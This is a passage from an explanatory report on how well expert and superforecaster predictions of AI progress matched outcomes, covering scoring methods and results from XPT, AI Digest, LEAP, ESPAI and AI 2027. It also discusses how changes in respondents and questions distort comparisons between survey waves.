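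The FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%. This may be partly because the survey asked some people for probabilities and others for years. Among people asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years (by 2073), the median answer was 10%, and only about 15% said 60% or more. So most of the forecasts near 100% for 2080 probably came from people asked for years. AI Impacts could check this by drawing a separate histogram for each wording. If each histogram had a single peak, the apparent split between "optimists" and "pessimists" would be a product of the questions, and there would be little point in a long debate between them.

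If the experts remained split into two camps, a single number still wouldn't show the split. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the decision theory behind these methods, also covers pooling through imprecise probabilities, where a group's opinion can be a range instead of one probability. For the 100 experts in the example, the range would be 5% to 95%. That is too wide to settle most decisions, but it wouldn't change if two people switched camps.

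## How expert forecasts of AI compared with what happened

Researchers can now check a fair number of AI forecasts made since 2021 against what happened. Most of these forecasts predicted benchmark scores one to three years ahead, so they are better evidence about the accuracy of short-range benchmark forecasts than about the accuracy of forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

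### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose an expert forecasts ten AI milestones, giving five of them a 20% chance and the other five an 80% chance.

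| Forecast | Milestones | Happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.40 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 |

The expert's score is 1.60 ÷ 10 = 0.16. A calibration curve plots the share of events that happened against their stated probability. AI reached 40% of the milestones that this expert gave a 20% chance, and all of those given an 80% chance. Both points lie above the diagonal, where a perfectly calibrated expert's points would fall, so AI reached the milestones more often than the expert expected.

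*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names calibration and resolution as the two key components of the score. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. In the example, 70% of the milestones happened, so answering 70% every time would score 0.21. The expert's forecasts of 20% and 80% were each 20 percentage points too low, which adds 0.04 to that score, but separating likely milestones from unlikely ones subtracts 0.09. An expert can therefore underestimate progress and still be worth consulting. If the same pattern held next time, an analyst could replace 20% with 40% and 80% with 100%, which would improve the score from 0.16 to 0.12.

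### The tournament of 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to each of four AI results that occurred. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
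|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to a benchmark score that then occurs. If each figure is the chance of a score at least that high, such a forecaster's figures should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The superforecasters' three figures were all 20.1% or less, which would happen by luck about once in 120 tries if the benchmarks were independent, but once in five if all three reflected a single surprise. The experts' figures were all 43.5% or less. Under the same two assumptions, the odds of that are about one in 12 and nearly one in two. These three benchmarks are therefore moderate evidence against the superforecasters and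 weak evidence against the experts.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

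The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

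Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores very poorly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence for the trend algorithm.

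The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The resolved questions therefore provide very little evidence about whether the worried or the unworried forecasters deserve more trust.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest's 421 respondents forecast results only a year ahead, and on benchmarks they did much better. In the table below, a ratio of 1 means the median forecaster predicted the amount of change exactly, and a ratio of 0.5 means they predicted half the actual change. Some starting values were out of date or changed during the survey (see the section on anchoring).

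| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast change ÷ actual change | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
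| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 77% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 | 73% |

The five benchmark ratios average almost exactly 1, so these forecasters show no general tendency to underestimate progress on benchmarks. But they were not typical, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers do.

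Epoch AI used the respondents' written reasons to identify two likely causes of the error on Cybench. Some respondents said the benchmark was hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that advertised their models' hacking ability. The second group was partly forecasting what companies would publish, much as Mayland was partly forecasting the Clay Institute's procedures.

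The results also have errors. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score comes from a different test than the starting score. Epoch AI initially recorded the final score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, and the share of ranges in the table may be based on the older figure. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks one of two stronger candidates might have scored higher.

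Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 77% of the 906 usable ranges contained it. That is surprisingly good, because people usually give ranges that are too narrow when they make numerical forecasts. But only 35% to 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. There were also only seven outcomes, and a different revenue figure alone could have moved the 77% figure by several points.

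The survey's probability forecasts were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three events are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended, so nobody could score that forecast.

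As in the XPT, people's long-run views were not clearly related to their short-run accuracy. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

### Forecasts that AI overtook early

LEAP's forecasts began to look too low within months. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the section contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier leading models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was too low,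 but with so few problems, two more or fewer correct answers would change the score by 13 percentage points.

Todd (2026) gives a broader review in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and gave higher forecasts than most members, but his were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd says the companies passed that figure by July. Forecasts of economic change were more accurate, as most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

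LEAP's time-horizon forecast shows how such errors can arise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in April and May 2026 expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's May update, published before the survey closed, already showed about 84% of that rise. The forecast growth, over just over eight months, implies a doubling about every seven months. This almost exactly matches the long-run pace from 2019 to early 2025, so the median forecast left out the acceleration that METR had since measured.

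The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran ESPAI for a fourth time in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Todd reports that the more than 1,000 researchers surveyed that December gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

With a median date of 2054, the researchers could still have given 2026 a small chance. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within about 29 years would imply roughly 4% within 21 months. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many of the surveyed researchers may have made the same assumption.

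### Trend lines as competitors

Since trend extrapolation did so well in the XPT, it is a natural standard for judging experts, but the analyst has to decide which years to use. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, gives an example in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. The projection for a year later is:

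future horizon = current horizon × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year to get a forecast of 20 hours, then raised it to 24 to allow for a faster recent pace. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 in March after correcting a bug. The measurement was too imprecise to rule out much, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra no longer found 24 hours plausible with ten months of progress to come. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours and concluded that she should forecast the next year from the previous year alone.

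That rule would have helped in 2026, but it would fail after an unusually good year. Todd faced the same choice in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell about halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though progress followed the faster trend. A fair comparison between experts and extrapolation therefore requires an analyst to choose the trend's starting date before the results are known, because afterward the analyst can always find a trend line that would have been more accurate than the experts.

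### Biology tests and laboratory work

Forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did on a written biology test, and faster than it did in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory procedures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the research paper on the study, reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

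Part of this error may have come from misjudging current abilities more than future progress. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. Respondents who didn't know how hard the test was for people, or how well the newest models were already doing, would have given dates that were too late even if they had judged the pace of progress correctly.

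A randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help novices do practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core tasks, some with only internet access and the rest with language models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared the results with forecasts from 77 people.

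| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two results differ by about one person, which is not a statistically significant difference. At a success rate of 27%, about 20 novices in the language-model group would have succeeded, but only about four did. The trial therefore can't exclude a small benefit, but it contradicts the median forecast.

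Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, with only 17 virologists, and that the differences between them are noisy. The virologists' larger error had little to do with AI. Their median forecasts were 10 percentage points higher for novices with language models than for novices without them, and the superforecasters' were 8 points higher. The virologists erred mainly by expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because the work had become easy for the virologists themselves.

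Both sets of forecasts were about models from roughly the same months of 2025. A forecaster who raised their expectations of AI after the virology test would have predicted the results of the laboratory trial less accurately.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast that AI has mostly lagged behind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. They estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65, then revised it to about 0.75 as more data came in.

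The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule against the forecasting model's central path, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. Against the path on the published graph, it was well behind, at 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the graph contained an error.

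The overall grade, like the survey forecasts in the previous section, depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo average within categories first, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They prefer the lower figures, which are less flattering to their own scenario.

A pace below 1 also doesn't prove that the forecasters expected too much progress. Todd points out that the scenario described the most likely course of events, which came earlier than the forecasters' median forecast. Someone who thinks progress could be slightly or much slower than the most likely path may expect an average pace quite close to 0.75.

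By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's pace. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. This test compares the forecast with another expert judgment rather than a measured outcome, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

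### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters have mostly been further off than experts on AI benchmarks. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to a summary by Sarma and colleagues, results on MATH and other benchmarks fell in the far upper tail of both AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

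This doesn't show that experts are generally better forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that experts often forecast poorly in their own fields, and that skill in forecasting one subject doesn't necessarily transfer to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change is often a good starting point. That assumption would have worked well for carbon capture and the laboratory trial, but badly for MATH.

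The experts' advantage may therefore come partly from expecting more change of every kind. One test would be to look at questions where AI progressed more slowly than the trend. If experts still did better on those, their advantage would reflect knowledge of the field rather than general optimism about technology. The existing results include too few such questions to tell.

LEAP's results also suggest that the difference between experts and superforecasters isn't fixed. In late 2025, the experts tended to expect more progress than the superforecasters when they disagreed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

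People who forecast AI capabilities well may do worse on its social effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart worked well for capabilities, but that politics has few such trends to extend.

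### Whether experts are biased toward slow progress

Benchmark forecasts from 2021, 2022 and late 2025 were mostly too low, and so were most forecasts of AI revenue. These misses are not all independent, so counting them overstates the evidence that experts consistently underestimate AI and that everyone should move their dates earlier.

Companies trained larger models and taught them to reason at length, which raised scores in mathematics, programming and biology together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide roughly as much evidence as this many independent ones:

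effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the forecast errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the ten are worth only about 1.8 independent questions. Ten independent forecasts from unbiased experts would all be too low about once in a thousand tries, but two would both be too low once in four. Nobody knows the true correlation, and adding benchmarks from the same year hardly helps, because the effective number of questions can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Forecasts from different years are more informative. Steinhardt's, the XPT's and LEAP's forecasts were all too low, while the AI Digest's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right on average. These results make a real bias among panels of experts and superforecasters more likely than not, but they don't show how large it is.

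Checking forecasts before their dates arrive can also show that they were too late, but not that they were too early. Suppose unbiased experts give 100 milestones a median date ten years away. After two years, AI has perhaps reached ten of them, all earlier than forecast. The experts will seem to have expected much slower progress than occurred, because the milestones that AI will reach late can't be counted yet. By 2026, ESPAI's date of 2054 could likewise have proved too late but not too early. The same applies to Todd's review, which came out in October and included forecasts for the end of December. A rising score can pass such a forecast early, but it can't fall short until the deadline. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, or by asking in advance for the probability that AI reaches each milestone by a fixed date.

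Survey designers also tend to pick benchmarks that current models fail but that AI companies are working on, which are the ones where fast progress is most likely. Experts might overestimate progress in a survey of problems that nobody was trying to solve.

The direction of the errors also varies by subject. Forecasters underestimated revenue, but they greatly overestimated public concern about technology and overestimated how much AI would help laboratory novices. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects are harder to forecast partly because there is less good data to extrapolate from. So even proof that benchmark forecasts are biased would not justify adjusting forecasts of AI's practical effects in the same direction.

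These results do not justify applying a single correction factor to expert forecasts. ESPAI's median forecast for the mathematics problem was about 29 years, and the event came in 1.75 years, so the forecast was too long by a factor of nearly 17. Dividing the 24 years in the 2023 HLMI forecast by 17 would have put HLMI in early 2025, which was plainly wrong. The AI Digest's benchmark results imply no correction, and AI 2027's results for 2025 imply a correction toward later dates.

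A correction for one panel and one type of question is easier to defend. LEAP asks the same people about many benchmarks, so its researchers could estimate the usual error on half of the resolved questions and test the correction on the other half, preferably from a later year. They would need results from many different periods, because with only two effectively independent outcomes, the standard error of an observed 50% frequency is about 35 percentage points, which is far too large for correcting a calibration curve. Until those results exist, someone using a panel's one-year benchmark forecast can show it beside both a long-run and a recent trend. If the panel's median matches only the slower trend, they should give high outcomes more weight than the panel does.

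There is hardly any data for estimating a correction to forecasts of dates decades away. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

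## Comparing ratings from different years

Forecasters can't yet check most long-range dates against events, but they can compare dates from successive surveys. When one survey of AI researchers puts HLMI in 2060 and the next puts it in 2047, readers can conclude that AI is moving faster than experts had thought only if similar people answered the same question by the same standard both times.

### Changed minds and changed members

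Between two waves of a survey, some respondents stay, some leave and others join. The change in the average has three parts:

total change = change among stayers
+ entrants' share of wave two × (entrants' average − stayers' average in wave two)
− leavers' share of wave one × (leavers' average − stayers' average in wave one)

The formula follows from arithmetic and needs no statistical assumptions. The wave-one average equals the stayers' average plus the leavers' share times the gap between leavers and stayers. The wave-two average has the same form, with entrants in place of leavers. Subtracting the wave-one average from the wave-two average gives the formula.

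Suppose 100 people name a year for some milestone. Before the next wave, 40 of them drop out and 60 new people join.

| | Wave one | Wave two |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60 people, 2050 | 60 people, 2050 |
| Leavers | 40 people, 2060 | – |
| Entrants | – | 60 people, 2040 |
| Average of all respondents | 2054 | 2045 |

The average falls by nine years, from 2054 to 2045, although nobody changed their mind. The entrants lower it by five years, 0.5 × (2040 − 2050), and the departures lower it by another four, −0.4 × (2060 − 2050). Turnover can also cancel a real change. If the stayers had moved from 2050 to 2059 and the entrants had said 2049, the average would have stayed at 2054.

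Medians can't be split up with this formula. ESPAI's published curve averages probabilities, so an analyst could apply the formula to the chance of HLMI by 2050, for example, but only roughly to the date when the curve reaches 50%.

### Changed questions and standards

Experts who answer in both years can also give different answers because the question was reworded, even if their views stayed the same. ESPAI's two wordings of the HLMI question produce forecasts 17 years apart, so switching from one to the other between surveys could cause a larger shift than any that AI Impacts has reported for HLMI.

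A definition's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. One ESPAI milestone is proving theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and "today" means a different year in each wave. If journals raise their standards as AI makes theorems easier to prove, the milestone gets harder. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in LEAP's AGI question by fixing the human standard at the performance of professionals in 2025, so the target won't rise as professionals get better tools.

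Reusing old milestones causes a different problem. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. A respondent who thinks AI is on the verge of doing a task may answer "one year" in every survey, which moves the forecast date later each time. If a forecast date passes before AI reaches the milestone, the next forecast also has to be later. Dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey subsequently moved later, and three moved earlier. These effects may explain some of that pattern. Exposure scores that rise when a newer AI model does the rating are a more extreme case, because the rater itself has changed.

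Because ESPAI asks for years from the present, it helps to look at the wait as well as the date.

| ESPAI wave | HLMI, 50% chance | Approximate wait | FAOL, 50% chance | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shrank by roughly the time that had passed. If respondents in 2022 had repeated the 2016 answer of "45 years", the date would have moved to 2067, and a reader might have taken this for growing pessimism.

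Analysts can also change a survey's forecast date after it closes by processing the same answers differently. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 wave. The figure later became 2060, which Grace and colleagues attribute to small changes in the code and data cleaning. Changing the averaging method had a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each parameter of the fitted curves, they got 2058 instead of 2061. Anyone who plots several waves should therefore recompute all of them with one method.

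### Panels and new samples

A panel, which asks the same people again, has no entrants, and an analyst can set the leavers aside. It also has less random error than two separate samples. If n people answer in each wave, and SD is the standard deviation of their answers, the standard error of the change is:

new samples: SD × √(2 ÷ n)
panel: SD × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

The retest correlation, r, measures how closely people's second answers follow their first. Suppose 50 people give probabilities in each wave, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and r is 0.8. The standard error of the change in the average is 20 × √(2 ÷ 50), or 4 points, if each wave surveys new people, and about 1.8 points if a panel of the same people answers both times. A five-point shift would be clear in the panel but could easily be chance in the separate samples. To match the panel's precision, a researcher would need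 250 new people in each wave.

The panel's advantage over new samples depends on people having stable views. If r is only 0.3, the panel's standard error rises to 3.3 points, not much better than with new samples. r may well be low for distant dates, which many respondents seem to make up on the spot. A survey that keeps half its members and replaces the rest has a standard error between those of a full panel and new samples, at 3.1 points when r is 0.8.

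Panels have their own problems. Members may become better forecasters through practice, or grow bored, and either would change their answers without any news about AI. Similarly, households in the Current Population Survey, the source of the American unemployment rate, report more unemployment in their first interview than in later ones. A panel can also become less representative over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, and by its last year the panel will lack people who have recently entered AI research unless the institute adds them. The Current Population Survey replaces about a quarter of its households each month, which keeps the sample up to date while letting researchers measure change among the households that remain.

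### The 13-year shift in ESPAI

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, and the pool grew between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it invited all the authors it could reach from those two conferences and four more venues. The new venues may have caused the shift in the HLMI date.

Grace and colleagues checked the effect of adding venues by comparing 2023 respondents from the original conferences with those from the added venues. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by only about 0.25 years. About 42% of the people who opened the survey had published only in the added venues, so including them should have moved the overall HLMI date by roughly 0.1 years. For FAOL the two groups differed by 6.3 years, which would account for perhaps 2.6 of the 48 years by which that date moved. The only other milestones with gaps of more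 than a year were beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

The researchers' backgrounds can't explain the shift either. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, the largest demographic difference that Grace and colleagues report for this question. If the share of such respondents rose by ten percentage points, the average forecast would move about one year earlier. Even if nobody in 2022 had taken their first degree in Asia and everybody in 2023 had, the shift would be only about 11 years.

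Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among people asked to name years, the shift to an earlier date had a p-value of 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL, on a test that discounts extreme answers. The mix of question wordings can't explain the shift either, since even the wording that gives later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

The change in forecast dates between the two surveys may still have other explanations. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the people who reached the later questions may have differed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to the order and flow of the questions, and question order is a plausible cause of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Authors at the same conference also change from year to year, which comparing venues within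 2023 can't detect. If AI Impacts could link the two sets of answers from even a modest number of people who took both surveys, it could check whether individuals had moved their dates.

Forecast dates for the 32 shorter-term milestones in both waves moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Because 14 months had passed between the waves, the average wait fell by a little over two years. Most of these milestones were expected within about ten years, so the proportional fall is closer to the one-third cut in the wait for HLMI than the raw shifts of one year and 13 years suggest.

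Most of the HLMI shift was therefore probably a real change of opinion in the field. The FAOL shift is less reliable. The forecast date for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress, and then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 date was only 20 years earlier than the 2016 one, so part of the drop in 2023 may just have reversed an unusually late answer in 2022.

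The 2024 wave should eventually help, but AI Impacts described its results only as "coming soon" in its account of the survey's methods. The four-year difference between the 2023 and 2024 forecasts for solving a long-standing mathematics problem could come partly or entirely from the method. ESPAI's 2023 forecast was 27 years, or 2050, based on an average of fitted curves. Todd's review gives about 2054 for the researchers surveyed in December 2024, which Todd describes as a median.

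### Asking the same people again

Unlike ESPAI's later waves, a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues went back to the original respondents. The team wrote to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Each of the 49 saw the same question wording as before. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant.

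That result is weak evidence of stability. The 14-year shift is larger than the shift in the 2023 ESPAI, and it was not statistically significant mainly because the group was so small. Answers about HLMI vary so much that even a panel needs many more than 49 people to measure the change well.

The 49 were also not typical of the 2016 respondents. Zhang and colleagues put the HLMI date for the whole 2016 sample at 2058, four years earlier than the date these 49 gave in the same survey. Comparing 2058 with 2076 would therefore show an 18-year shift, four years of which came from the difference in who replied. Where people studied may partly explain the four-year gap. Only 14% of those who replied had been undergraduates in Asia, against 29% of those who did not reply, and researchers who studied there tend to expect HLMI sooner.

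The HLMI date from Zhang and colleagues' new sample is 2060, almost the same as the 2058 date from 2016, and they interpret this as a sign of stable views. However, the new sample was given an easier definition of HLMI, which should have produced earlier dates. If opinion had moved a decade later and the easier definition had moved the answers a decade earlier, the result would have been much the same. Researchers' expectations of AI in the nearer future can also change a lot while the HLMI date stays stable. The expected date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034.

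LEAP's repeat of its question about AI's impact by 2040 had more people (264) and a shorter gap (nine months). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

These shifts are small but probably not due to chance. About a quarter of the 264 people moved up or down by more than one level. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 of a level. The standard error of the average change would then be about 0.06 for 200 experts and about 0.13 for 50 superforecasters, so both groups moved by around three standard errors. This calculation doesn't show why they moved. The gap between the groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, possibly because both had responded to the same evidence or because the superforecasters had learned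 what the experts thought.

The same comparison is possible for single forecasters who publish regular updates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The forecaster was the same both times, but several inputs changed. The group switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon benchmark, added new models, and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

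Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling rate, which is roughly a third of the total shift. The lower requirement may be right, but it reflects a new view of how much capability the job takes, so a reader who attributed the whole shift to faster progress would overestimate the acceleration.

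By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These two forecasts are comparable because they concern the same milestone. Comparing the November date with the April date for an automated coder would mix two milestones, and would understate the change if the researcher is harder to build.

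Public forecasting sites don't control who forecasts from year to year, since anyone can join or leave. Grace and colleagues cite Metaculus, whose median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Some of that shift may come from a change in who was forecasting.

### Correcting for who answered

Economists have faced this problem with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions about the American economy since 1968. Its members join, leave and skip rounds. In 2011, Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams criticized the usual practice of treating changes in the survey's average as changes in expectations. They recommended comparing the predictions of forecasters who had answered in both periods.

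That correction assumes the people who skipped the second wave changed their views as much as those who answered both. An analyst who doubts this can calculate how far off the estimate could be. Suppose 80 of 100 panelists answer both waves, and their average probability rises from 40% to 45%. The other 20 also averaged 40% in the first wave but skipped the second. Their new average could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true change for the whole panel is between −4 and +16 points. A range this wide is rarely useful as a forecast, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing panelists.

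When a survey draws a new sample for each wave, analysts usually correct for changes in the mix of respondents by reweighting. They divide respondents into groups, such as by region or by whether they work in academia or industry, and give each group the same weight in every wave. This works if new members of a group hold the same views as the members they replace. It doesn't correct for differences the analysts haven't recorded, such as whether a researcher joined the field because of ChatGPT.

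### Correcting for strictness

Even when a survey keeps the same experts, they can apply a different standard from one year to the next. Vasile Rus, one of the OECD's experts, pictured a more general system in 2021 than he had in 2016. Researchers comparing capability ratings across years therefore need to separate changes in how strictly experts rate from changes in what AI systems can do.

When raters change gradually, cases scored by both earlier and later raters can link their ratings. In a hypothetical example, two people rate AI systems from three years on a ten-point scale, and both rate the 2025 system.

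| | Rater A | Rater B | Raw average | Adjusted to A's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 system | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 2026 system | – | 6 | 6 | 7 |

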